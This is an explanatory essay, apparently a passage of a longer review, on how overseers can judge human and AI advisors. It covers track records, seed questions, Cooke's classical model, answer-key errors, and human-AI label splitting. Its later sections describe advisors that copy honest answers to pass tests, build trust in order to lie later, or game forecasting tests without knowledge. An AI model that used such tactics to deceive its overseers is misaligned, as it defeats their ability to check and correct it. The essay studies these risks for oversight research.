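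The 67% is less reassuring than it may seem. These people had watched the assistant be right four times, and most of them then gave up a correct answer because it argued for a wrong one. The good record made them easier to mislead, even though four correct answers out of four are weak evidence. That record is compatible with an error rate as high as 53%, and someone guessing between two options would get all four right one time in sixteen. Participants could also have learned more from the bad record. On questions with two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer.

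Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI assistants and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than building it up from nothing. In Experiment 4, when the AI disagreed with participants in their first conversation, before it had any record, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. But experience also seems to add some trust. In Experiment 3, people who had seen proof that the assistant was right followed it into error more often (67% compared with 38%) than those who had talked to the same kind of assistant without seeing proof.

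Experiment 4 also compared AI advisors with human ones, with 263 people making the decisions. Over all five conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI a lot but made no significant difference for humans. These results don't show that people would prefer an AI system to a human expert, because the human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge, and in about half the conversations they were defending an answer they had not chosen themselves. Even when they defended the correct answer, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with about 5% of the AI's.

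If true claims were easier to defend than false ones, people might be able to judge advisors without knowing later outcomes. Jones and colleagues found such an advantage only under some conditions. Human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time when they defended the truth and 33% when they defended a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, a smaller gap that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers pooled all the AI conversations in which truth and track record were independent. They estimated that the advantage of truth was about 17 percentage points for people who had been 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point for people who had been 50% confident. An overseer who lacks the relevant expertise will usually be, or ought to be, closer to 50% confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in any case, since 45% of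 the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

When participants in Experiment 3 received no feedback, they accepted 81% of the true answers they had at first disagreed with, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet by the last conversation, the unhelpful assistant was no less persuasive than the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

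Seeing the outcomes didn't help people work out why an advisor was wrong, either. In Experiment 1, participants rated it about as likely that the unhelpful assistant had made honest errors (an average of 5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead them. An overseer who makes the same mistake might try to correct a dishonest advisor by giving it better reference material.

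The experiments were short, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. People who use the same assistant for months, with money at stake, may learn more. But they may get worse feedback, since real outcomes often come late and have several causes.

### When advisors follow the leader

Track records can also fail when they are public and correctly scored. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. The true figure is one of six values from 0 to 1. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also predict the next toss. A scientist who gave heads a 30% chance scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails. Each scientist's track record is the average of their scores, and everyone can see it.

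In one version of the model, the scientists rank each other but learn only from their own tosses. In another, they also move their beliefs towards the average belief of the scientists with the best records. The most selective listen to the top 5% and the least selective to the top half. Huang found that following the best performers made the community less accurate over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs. The scientists whom others listened to most were also much less likely to be the accurate ones.

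In the early rounds, some scientists have good records only because they were lucky. Others adopt their mistaken beliefs, and soon everyone believes nearly the same thing. Later records can't correct the mistake, because people with nearly the same beliefs make nearly the same predictions. In Huang's example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two scientists put the figure at 70% and 72%. By the standard used above for comparing two labellers, it would take about 16,000 tosses to tell from their scores which of them is right. Being unable to tell hardly matters when the estimates are only two percentage points apart and one is correct, but it matters a great deal when the whole community's estimates are close together and far from the truth.

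The most effective remedy was for the scientists to ignore each other's advice for the first 50 rounds and then follow those with the best records, which made them much more accurate. Having half of them choose whom to listen to at random kept opinions more varied but helped less, because the random choices included people with bad records. Huang doubts that real communities can easily adopt either remedy, because waiting takes a lot of time and resources, and each scientist has a reason to let somebody else listen to the poor performers.

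Unlike the chemistry overseer, who is a novice, her scientists gather their own evidence, so her result applies more to the candidates than to the overseer. If the eight candidates never see each other's answers, the overseer's situation is closer to the version without shared advice, where records became better at identifying the accurate scientists over time. But if the candidates can see who is leading and copy that candidate, their answers will become more alike and the overseer will no longer be able to tell them apart by their records. With Herrmann's method, the overseer would still do almost as well as the best advisor, but that advisor might be worse than it would have been without copying. Collecting every candidate's answer before publishing any scores is therefore safer.

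### Records from one task applied to another

An advisor's track record shows how it did on past questions, but the overseer wants to know how it will do on new ones, and success rates can differ widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, according to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

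Monitoring and writing serving code probably both look like AI engineering to someone outside the field. An overseer who had watched 300 monitoring tasks would know the success rate on those to within about five percentage points. As a prediction of success at writing serving code, that rate would be wrong by 54 points, and watching more monitoring tasks wouldn't reduce the error. A record can also go out of date quickly. In the same estimates, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An overseer who relied on the March figure in October would have trusted the agents too little.

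Superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in predicting geopolitical events, had a similar problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, but an overseer might have discounted their forecasts because they have an obvious interest in optimism.

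This is good evidence that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI, but it is weaker evidence about whom to trust next. Most of the forecasts were about the same trend, so faster AI progress than expected could by itself make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. They therefore count for much less than the same number of independent outcomes. Somebody who always predicts rapid progress will also have an excellent record after 18 months of rapid progress, whether or not they understand its causes.

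An overseer can avoid guessing which tasks are alike by checking a random sample of the job itself. Suppose the chemistry overseer picks 300 of the 10,000 questions at random and pays a laboratory to run the experiments that settle them. The labeller's success rate on those 300 is a fair estimate for the rest. This works only if an experiment can settle every question in the sample. If the overseer replaces questions that are hard to settle with easier ones, the estimate will apply only to questions that are easy to settle.

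Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers now need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, the forecast can't be checked against an outcome. Even if they win, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other party. A factory that asks an advisor which of two chemical processes would be safer has the same problem, because it will probably build only one of them.

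## Screening labellers with questions whose answers are known

The overseer can't delay a labelling job until outcomes are known, but many chemistry questions already have established answers. The overseer can put these to the candidates and mark the replies at once. A question used this way to measure a candidate's accuracy is called a seed question, or gold question.

Suppose the overseer has 300 questions with known answers and mixes them at random into the 10,000 real ones. The labellers answer all 10,300 without knowing which ones the overseer will mark. The overseer can then estimate each labeller's accuracy under working conditions. The overseer can also catch a labeller who starts well and then becomes careless, which a test before the job can't do.

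The overseer can then drop every labeller who falls below a pass mark. Another option is to have several labellers answer each question and give the better ones more votes. If every question has two possible answers and the labellers make mistakes independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% labeller therefore outvotes two 70% labellers but not three. A labeller who guesses gets no weight. The formula gives too much weight to labellers with the same blind spots, such as three models trained on similar data, because it counts one shared mistake as three separate votes.

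### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have used seed questions since the 1980s to decide how much weight to give each expert. Their best-known method is Roger Cooke's "classical model", meant for quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how fast an ice sheet will shrink. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure. The analyst first collects seed questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.

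Each expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. A chemist who gives 30, 50 and 70 for the percentage yield of a reaction thinks there is a 5% chance the yield is below 30, an even chance it is below 50, and a 5% chance it is above 70. These numbers divide the possible yields into four intervals. If the chemist judges uncertainty well, the true values will fall into the four intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

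The analyst compares these expected shares, p₁ to p₄, with the shares s₁ to s₄ that actually occurred over M seed questions:

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is zero if the shares match exactly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

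An expert can be well calibrated and still not very helpful, because the ranges are so wide. The information score therefore measures how much narrower the expert's estimates are than an even spread over all possible values. If w₁ to w₄ are the widths of the four intervals as shares of the whole range, the score for one question is

p₁ ln(p₁/w₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/w₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/w₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/w₄)

and the analyst averages it over the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but it is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

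Suppose three chemists predict the yields of ten reactions. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three give a middle estimate of 50 every time and differ only in the width of their ranges. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Chemist | Estimates | True yields in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 80% |
| Ben | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
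| Carla | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0% |

Carla's estimates were the most precise, but six of the ten yields fell outside her ranges, and she had expected only about one to. If the analyst had asked only for best guesses, the three chemists would have looked equally good.

The analyst then combines the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the percentiles would be easier but can give badly wrong results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

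Many real experts do no better than Carla. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' risk of dying within 30 days, and only two scored above 0.05. Both were surgical residents, and together they received 93% of the weight. Their risk estimates were lower than the group's average, so the weighting changed the results noticeably.

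### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Weights that work well on the seed questions may not work on other questions. Researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions a study set out to answer, so they hold back some of the seed questions instead. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this with 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the combined estimates on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used to set and score the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the held-back test to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of Cooke's weights doing better in at least 42 studies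 would be about two in ten million.

These wins are on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on the held-back questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke's weights won on the combined score because they gave narrower ranges. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* reports the same trade-off in a large study of food-borne disease. An overseer who mainly wants to avoid false precision might reasonably prefer equal weights.

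The weights also added little to the accuracy of single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the gain came from asking experts about their uncertainty. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

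Cooke and colleagues found stronger support for seed questions in general by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. If good scores were only luck, the gap between the best and worst experts would have stayed about the same. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance could explain, so some experts were consistently better than others throughout a study.

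Earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found an advantage for the weights in nine of 14 studies, a result that was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in an analysis of 28 studies, but not in a later one of 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest, which Cooke considers unfair to his method. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher removes one tail from the record, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head likewise gives that head a 32% chance, so the test makes a sensible forecast look bad.

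This is a good objection to those tests, but Cooke has an obvious interest in the outcome and helped to run the later tests on 33 and 49 studies. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tested the weights without him on 62 mostly older studies and also found a significant advantage. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) criticised the model, and Cooke (2015) replied that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts performed.

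Another weakness is that the weights depend heavily on a few answers. Hanea and Nane warn that with ten seed questions, calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 don't show that one expert is much better calibrated than the other. But if the two are equally informative, the model gives the higher scorer about twice the weight. The formula for scoring calibration matters too. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five such formulas to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies and found that they behaved differently.

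All the held-back questions were seed questions, so the tests can't show that good scores carry over to another kind of task. Hanea and Nane say that researchers still don't know how well experts extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. This gives the chemistry overseer a reason to write seed questions in exactly the same form as the real ones.

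### How AI developers choose labellers

OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company selected them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers by quality, and the researchers measured how often these labels matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but didn't apply these minimums strictly.

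The researchers used their own opinions as the correct answers. This makes sense when the aim is to find people who share the developer's idea of a good answer, but it can't identify good chemists unless the researchers know chemistry.

Google DeepMind chose raters less selectively for a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid online research, from a pool filtered for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Individual raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five raters matched them 80.6% of the time. By a later round, individual raters from the same pool had reached 82.7%. Weaker raters may have dropped out, but if practice explains much of the improvement, a test before the job would reject some people who would have become good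 at it.

For specialist questions, developers may hire several groups of experts and compare their work. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba did this when it checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists reviewed each question and answer, and AI models attempted each question eight times. Two outside teams then separately proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decisions. Several people had to miss an error for it to remain, but Alibaba still had to know whom to hire for each job.

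Developers can screen the finished data as well as the people or models that produce it. But in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written training data can pass a screen and still do harm.

### Who wrote the answer key

With seed questions, the overseer needs to find someone who can write a correct answer key instead of having to recognise a good labeller. Writing the key is a smaller job than labelling everything. A chemist who writes 300 answers does 3% of the work of labelling all 10,000 items, and the overseer can use the same key to test all eight candidates. Some answers can come from experiments instead of a chemist's opinion. Hanea and Nane recommend that one or two experts in the field help write the seed questions for Cooke's model, the best-tested method of weighting experts. Someone has to choose these experts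 without using the model, and they can't then take part in the study.

Errors in the answer key do the most harm when a candidate shares them. Suppose the key is wrong on ten of 100 questions. One labeller answers 95 correctly, including those ten, and scores 85. A second labeller learned from the same outdated textbook as the key's author, makes the same ten mistakes and no others, and scores 100. The overseer would hire the second labeller, even though the first is more accurate.

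GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, illustrates how hard it can be to check an answer key. Its makers tested the questions on highly skilled people from outside the relevant field, who had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, when guessing would give 25%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). This is strong evidence that an overseer can't replace expertise with half an hour of web searching, at least on questions written to be hard to answer that way.

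People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field agreed with the answer key only 65% of the time, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Some of the remaining disagreements are probably the experts' own mistakes, but we can't tell how many from the percentages. GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

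An answer key can be much more reliable if it includes only questions on which two experts agree. Suppose two chemists separately answer four-option questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They will agree on about 81% of the questions, and only about 0.4% of the agreed answers will be wrong. But if they share a textbook error, it will end up in the key. The questions they agree on are also likely to be easier than the rest, so a labeller's score on them may be higher than the labeller's accuracy on the whole job.

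The error rate reported for Humanity's Last Exam depends considerably on what counts as an error. In a later check, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. For biology, chemistry and health, they reported 18%, which rises to 25% if one expert's objection is enough. FutureHouse's figure was 29%, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from the rule for counting objections.

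Zhai and colleagues accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected unclear wording or notation, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored seven to ten percentage points higher on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. AI models helped to find and fix the errors, which may have shifted the new answer key somewhat towards the answers that models tend to give.

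Candidates' answers can help an overseer find mistakes in an answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested AI models on four statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. Checking these against the original exam materials revealed two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Most of the other flagged questions were hard or depended on images. The method saves an expert's time by picking out the questions worth checking, but it misses any mistake that the key and most of the models share.

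### Dividing the labels between people and AI

An overseer with a reliable answer key can also find out which questions to give to people and which to an AI model. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by its Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. They accepted the verdict if this share was above 62%, and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters.

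The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. Only 280 sentences went to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%, so people corrected more errors than they introduced. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the result is slightly inflated, but the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

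The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They raised it from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence relied on it too much, and did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The same happened when people saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Showing the verdict alone did not cause statistically significant over-reliance. Neither did showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, but this also didn't help people when the AI was right.

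When evidence-assisted raters judged the uncertain sentences, the combination reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the same pool of raters gave the unassisted ratings first. When Jain and colleagues tested more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped. Showing these raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than raters without assistance.

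The method also doesn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. By the study's figures, about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that the method never sent to a person had the wrong label. Measuring how often a confident AI is wrong requires reference labels, which in this study came from other human raters whom the researchers considered high quality.

A larger follow-up found much less benefit from combining people and AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all questions, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to take would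 have reached 78%.

In practice, the researchers found no reliable way to choose between the two sources' answers. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human and AI raters. Even with the best selection rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was too poor a guide to whether it was right. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

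With assistance, people's mistakes became more like the AI's. In one method, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Another method, which used Gemini to split questions into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues didn't design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, but the drop was similar for both methods. An overseer would miss this drop unless they scored assisted labellers separately on the seed questions that the AI gets wrong.

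## Advisors who aim to pass the test

Seed questions and track records are good at exposing honest advisors who don't know enough. They are less reliable against a strategic advisor, which chooses its answers to be selected or believed, whatever it knows. Suppose a chemistry labeller is either honest or secretly working for a solvent manufacturer, and the overseer thinks the two equally likely. The manufacturer's labeller knows just as much chemistry and will approve false claims about the solvent once it has the job. During the test, it gives exactly the answers an honest labeller would give, so the overseer should still think the two equally likely afterwards.

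Under Bayes' rule, each answer changes the odds that the labeller is honest as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an honest labeller gives this answer) / (chance that the manufacturer's labeller gives it)

An honest labeller and one who aims to pass the test are equally likely to answer each item correctly, so correct answers don't help to tell them apart. If the probability that the labeller is honest is 0.5 before the test, it is still 0.5 after 20 or 20,000 correct answers. The test does rule out candidates who know no chemistry, because they wouldn't know what answers an honest chemist would give.

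The copying has to be nearly perfect, though. If the manufacturer's labeller slips on 1% of the items and an honest one never does, 300 answers without a slip raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 95%. If it slips on 0.1%, the probability rises only to 57%.

Hiding the 300 seed questions among the 10,000 real ones makes copying harder. If the labeller falsifies 100 answers at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is to a seed question. If it falsifies ten, the chance is only 26%, and even then a single wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Seed questions don't help if the labeller lies only about one solvent and none of them mentions it. An overseer who doesn't know what a labeller might want to lie about won't know which questions to include.

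### Telling the truth in order to be believed later

A dishonest advisor may have good reason to be truthful for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy, and who can show reliability only through their actions. Sobel found that people benefit from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and that in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

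Whether an enemy benefits from waiting to lie depends on how much the later questions are worth. Suppose an overseer will ask ten yes-or-no questions worth one unit each, then one worth 100, and will stop listening after one lie. The enemy loses whatever the overseer gains from true advice, and gains whatever the overseer loses by believing a lie. An enemy who lies on the first question gains one unit. An enemy who tells the truth ten times loses ten units but can then gain 100, for a net gain of 90. If the last question were worth only five units, waiting would lead to a net loss of five, so the enemy would do better to lie at once.

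The overseer can work this out too. If every enemy waited for the large question, ten true answers would not be evidence that an advisor is a friend. With friends and enemies equally common, advice on the large question would be right half the time. A good record deserves trust only to the extent that some enemies lie early. If half of them lie on one of the small questions, an advisor who answers all ten truthfully is a friend with probability two-thirds, and the enemies who waited gain as much from that extra trust as the friends do.

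Starting with small stakes is a common precaution, and Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, worked out when it is the best arrangement. In their model, the decision-maker has the hidden motive. The advisor knows the facts but doesn't know whether the decision-maker shares the advisor's aims. If their interests may conflict sharply, it is best for both to start with minor decisions and move on to more important ones. A biased decision-maker then often behaves well at first, because misbehaving would lose them good information on the larger decisions later. The sharper the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions should be and the faster the stakes should grow.

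The overseer's problem is the mirror image of this one, so the details may not carry over. But in both cases the final decision is the largest, and nothing restrains a dishonest party on it because there is no later decision to behave well for. In a labelling job, each of the 10,000 labels matters about equally, so the danger is instead a labeller who behaves well until the checks stop.

### Passing a forecasting test without knowing anything

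An advisor who gives probabilities may be able to pass a test without any knowledge. If an advisor gives a reaction a 70% chance of working and the reaction fails, the forecast may still have been right, so the overseer has to judge a long series of forecasts together.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, begin with a very simple test, which compares the advisor's average forecast with how often the event happened. An advisor who knows nothing can pass it with this rule:

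- If the average forecast so far is below the actual frequency, forecast 100%.
- If it is above, forecast 0%.
- If they are equal, forecast 50%.

Suppose the first forecast is 50% and the reaction works. The forecasts now total 0.5 less than the number of successes, so the advisor forecasts 100% next. If that reaction works too, the gap stays the same. If it fails, the forecasts total 0.5 more than the number of successes, and the advisor switches to 0%. The totals are never more than 0.5 apart, so after 50 reactions the average forecast is within one percentage point of the true frequency, whatever the outcomes were.

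This advisor would be easy to expose, because almost every forecast is 0% or 100% and many may be wrong. The usual calibration test is stricter because it checks each forecast level separately. For example, reactions given a 70% chance should have worked about 70% of the time. But *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) recounts that in 1998 Foster and Vohra constructed a method that passes this test too. The forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random and passes however the outcomes turn out, without knowing anything about what produces them.

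Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. According to the summary in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013), he found that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, a completely uninformed one can invent forecasts that are also likely to pass. His proof covered only some kinds of test. Olszewski and Sandroni removed this restriction in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008). They assumed only that the test rarely rejects a forecaster whose probabilities are correct, and showed that an ignorant forecaster can then avoid rejection for any number of rounds chosen in advance.

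The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature chooses P, the true probabilities of all possible sequences of outcomes. The forecaster announces a theory, which is also a complete set of probabilities, and may draw it at random from a lottery ζ. Let V(P, ζ) be the chance that the forecaster passes, and suppose the test rejects a true expert with probability at most ε.

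1. A forecaster who knew P could announce P and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. So for every P, there is some ζ for which V(P, ζ) ≥ 1 − ε.
2. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise can guarantee as much without knowing the opponent's strategy as by responding to it: max over ζ of (min over P of V) = min over P of (max over ζ of V).
3. Step 1 makes the right-hand side at least 1 − ε, so the left-hand side is too. There is therefore a single lottery ζ that passes with about that probability against every P, and the forecaster can use it without knowing which P is true.

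Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. Players who know how often their opponent chooses each move can always at least break even on average. Players who know nothing about their opponent can also break even by choosing each move a third of the time.

The minimax theorem requires that the test end after a fixed number of rounds and that any mixture of two possible sets of probabilities also be possible. If a test has no deadline, the forecaster can pick some round m and apply the argument to the test as it stands at that round.

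Pomatto gives an example of such a lottery. The overseer passes anyone whose theory made the observed outcomes more probable than a fair coin would have. Ten rounds have 1,024 possible sequences, each with probability 1/1,024 under a fair coin. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This is higher than the coin's probability for every sequence except the excluded one, so the forecaster has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing.

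The overseer could demand that a theory make the outcomes 100 times as probable as a fair coin does. If the outcomes really are coin tosses, a forecaster can then pass at most 1% of the time, whatever they announce. But an expert who correctly says the outcomes are coin tosses will also fail. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, given enough rounds, a test of this kind can work if everyone knows the true probabilities aren't close to 50% too often. No matter how the ignorant forecaster randomises, they will then be likely to fail on at least one possible process.

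More prior knowledge can help the overseer more. If only two theories are possible and the data can separate them, an ignorant forecaster has to guess between them and can't guarantee a chance of passing much above one half. Some prior knowledge helps only if the data are infinite. In an example from Sandroni and Shmaya, the overseer knows that the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias, but the impossibility result still holds for any finite amount of data.

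The ignorant forecaster also has to know the test, or at least how likely the overseer is to choose each of several tests. Drawing a test at random is therefore no protection if the forecaster knows those probabilities, but keeping them secret can be. In a small example with two rounds, an ignorant forecaster who anticipates the test can pass with probability close to 3/8, but an overseer who anticipates how the forecaster will randomize can hold that probability to 2/8.

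Asking for more than the next forecast helps only to a limited extent. If the forecaster announces only one round's probabilities at a time, the overseer never learns what they would have said after a different history. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can then avoid rejection indefinitely. If the forecaster has to state a complete theory at the start, there are tests that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing forever, but there is no date by which they will have failed. An overseer could approximate a complete theory from an AI model by running copies of it on many invented histories. That still wouldn't set a deadline, because the proof for finite data already assumes that the overseer has the complete theory.

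### Comparing two forecasters

But if a second forecaster does know the probabilities, a simple test can identify which of the two is informed, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) showed in *Comparative testing of experts*. The overseer can reach any desired degree of certainty within a fixed time, without knowing the true probabilities.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the difference by considering what happens when the probabilities are themselves chosen at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a laboratory will spend the month using a good catalyst, with which 90% of reactions work, or a bad one, with which 10% do. A forecaster who knows about the toss but not its result will correctly give the first reaction a 50% chance of working, and a test that must never reject correct probabilities has to accept that forecast. A colleague who has read the catalyst's label will say 90% or 10%,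 and the results will soon show that the colleague knows more.

The test uses the likelihood ratio. After each reaction, the overseer multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by the probability that the first gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the second gave to it. Suppose the first forecaster always says 90%, which is correct, and the second always says 50%. A success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

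0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37

per round, in units called nats. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so reaching them takes about 13 rounds. Eight rounds are enough if every reaction works, and a couple of early failures can make it take considerably longer. If the second forecaster were the one with the correct probabilities, the chance that the odds would ever reach 100 to 1 in favour of the first would be at most 1%.

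Closer forecasts take much longer to tell apart. If the second forecaster says 80% instead of 50%, the evidence grows by only 0.037 nats a round, and the overseer needs about 126 rounds. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, describe Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result as showing that either the test identifies the informed expert or the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the informed one's.

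Close forecasts are nearly as useful as correct ones to an overseer who only wants good forecasts. But a forecaster can also produce close forecasts by copying an expert, and may stop copying when a question matters to them. Comparison works because the ignorant forecaster can't predict what the informed one will say. This is another reason to collect all the answers before the forecasters can see each other's.

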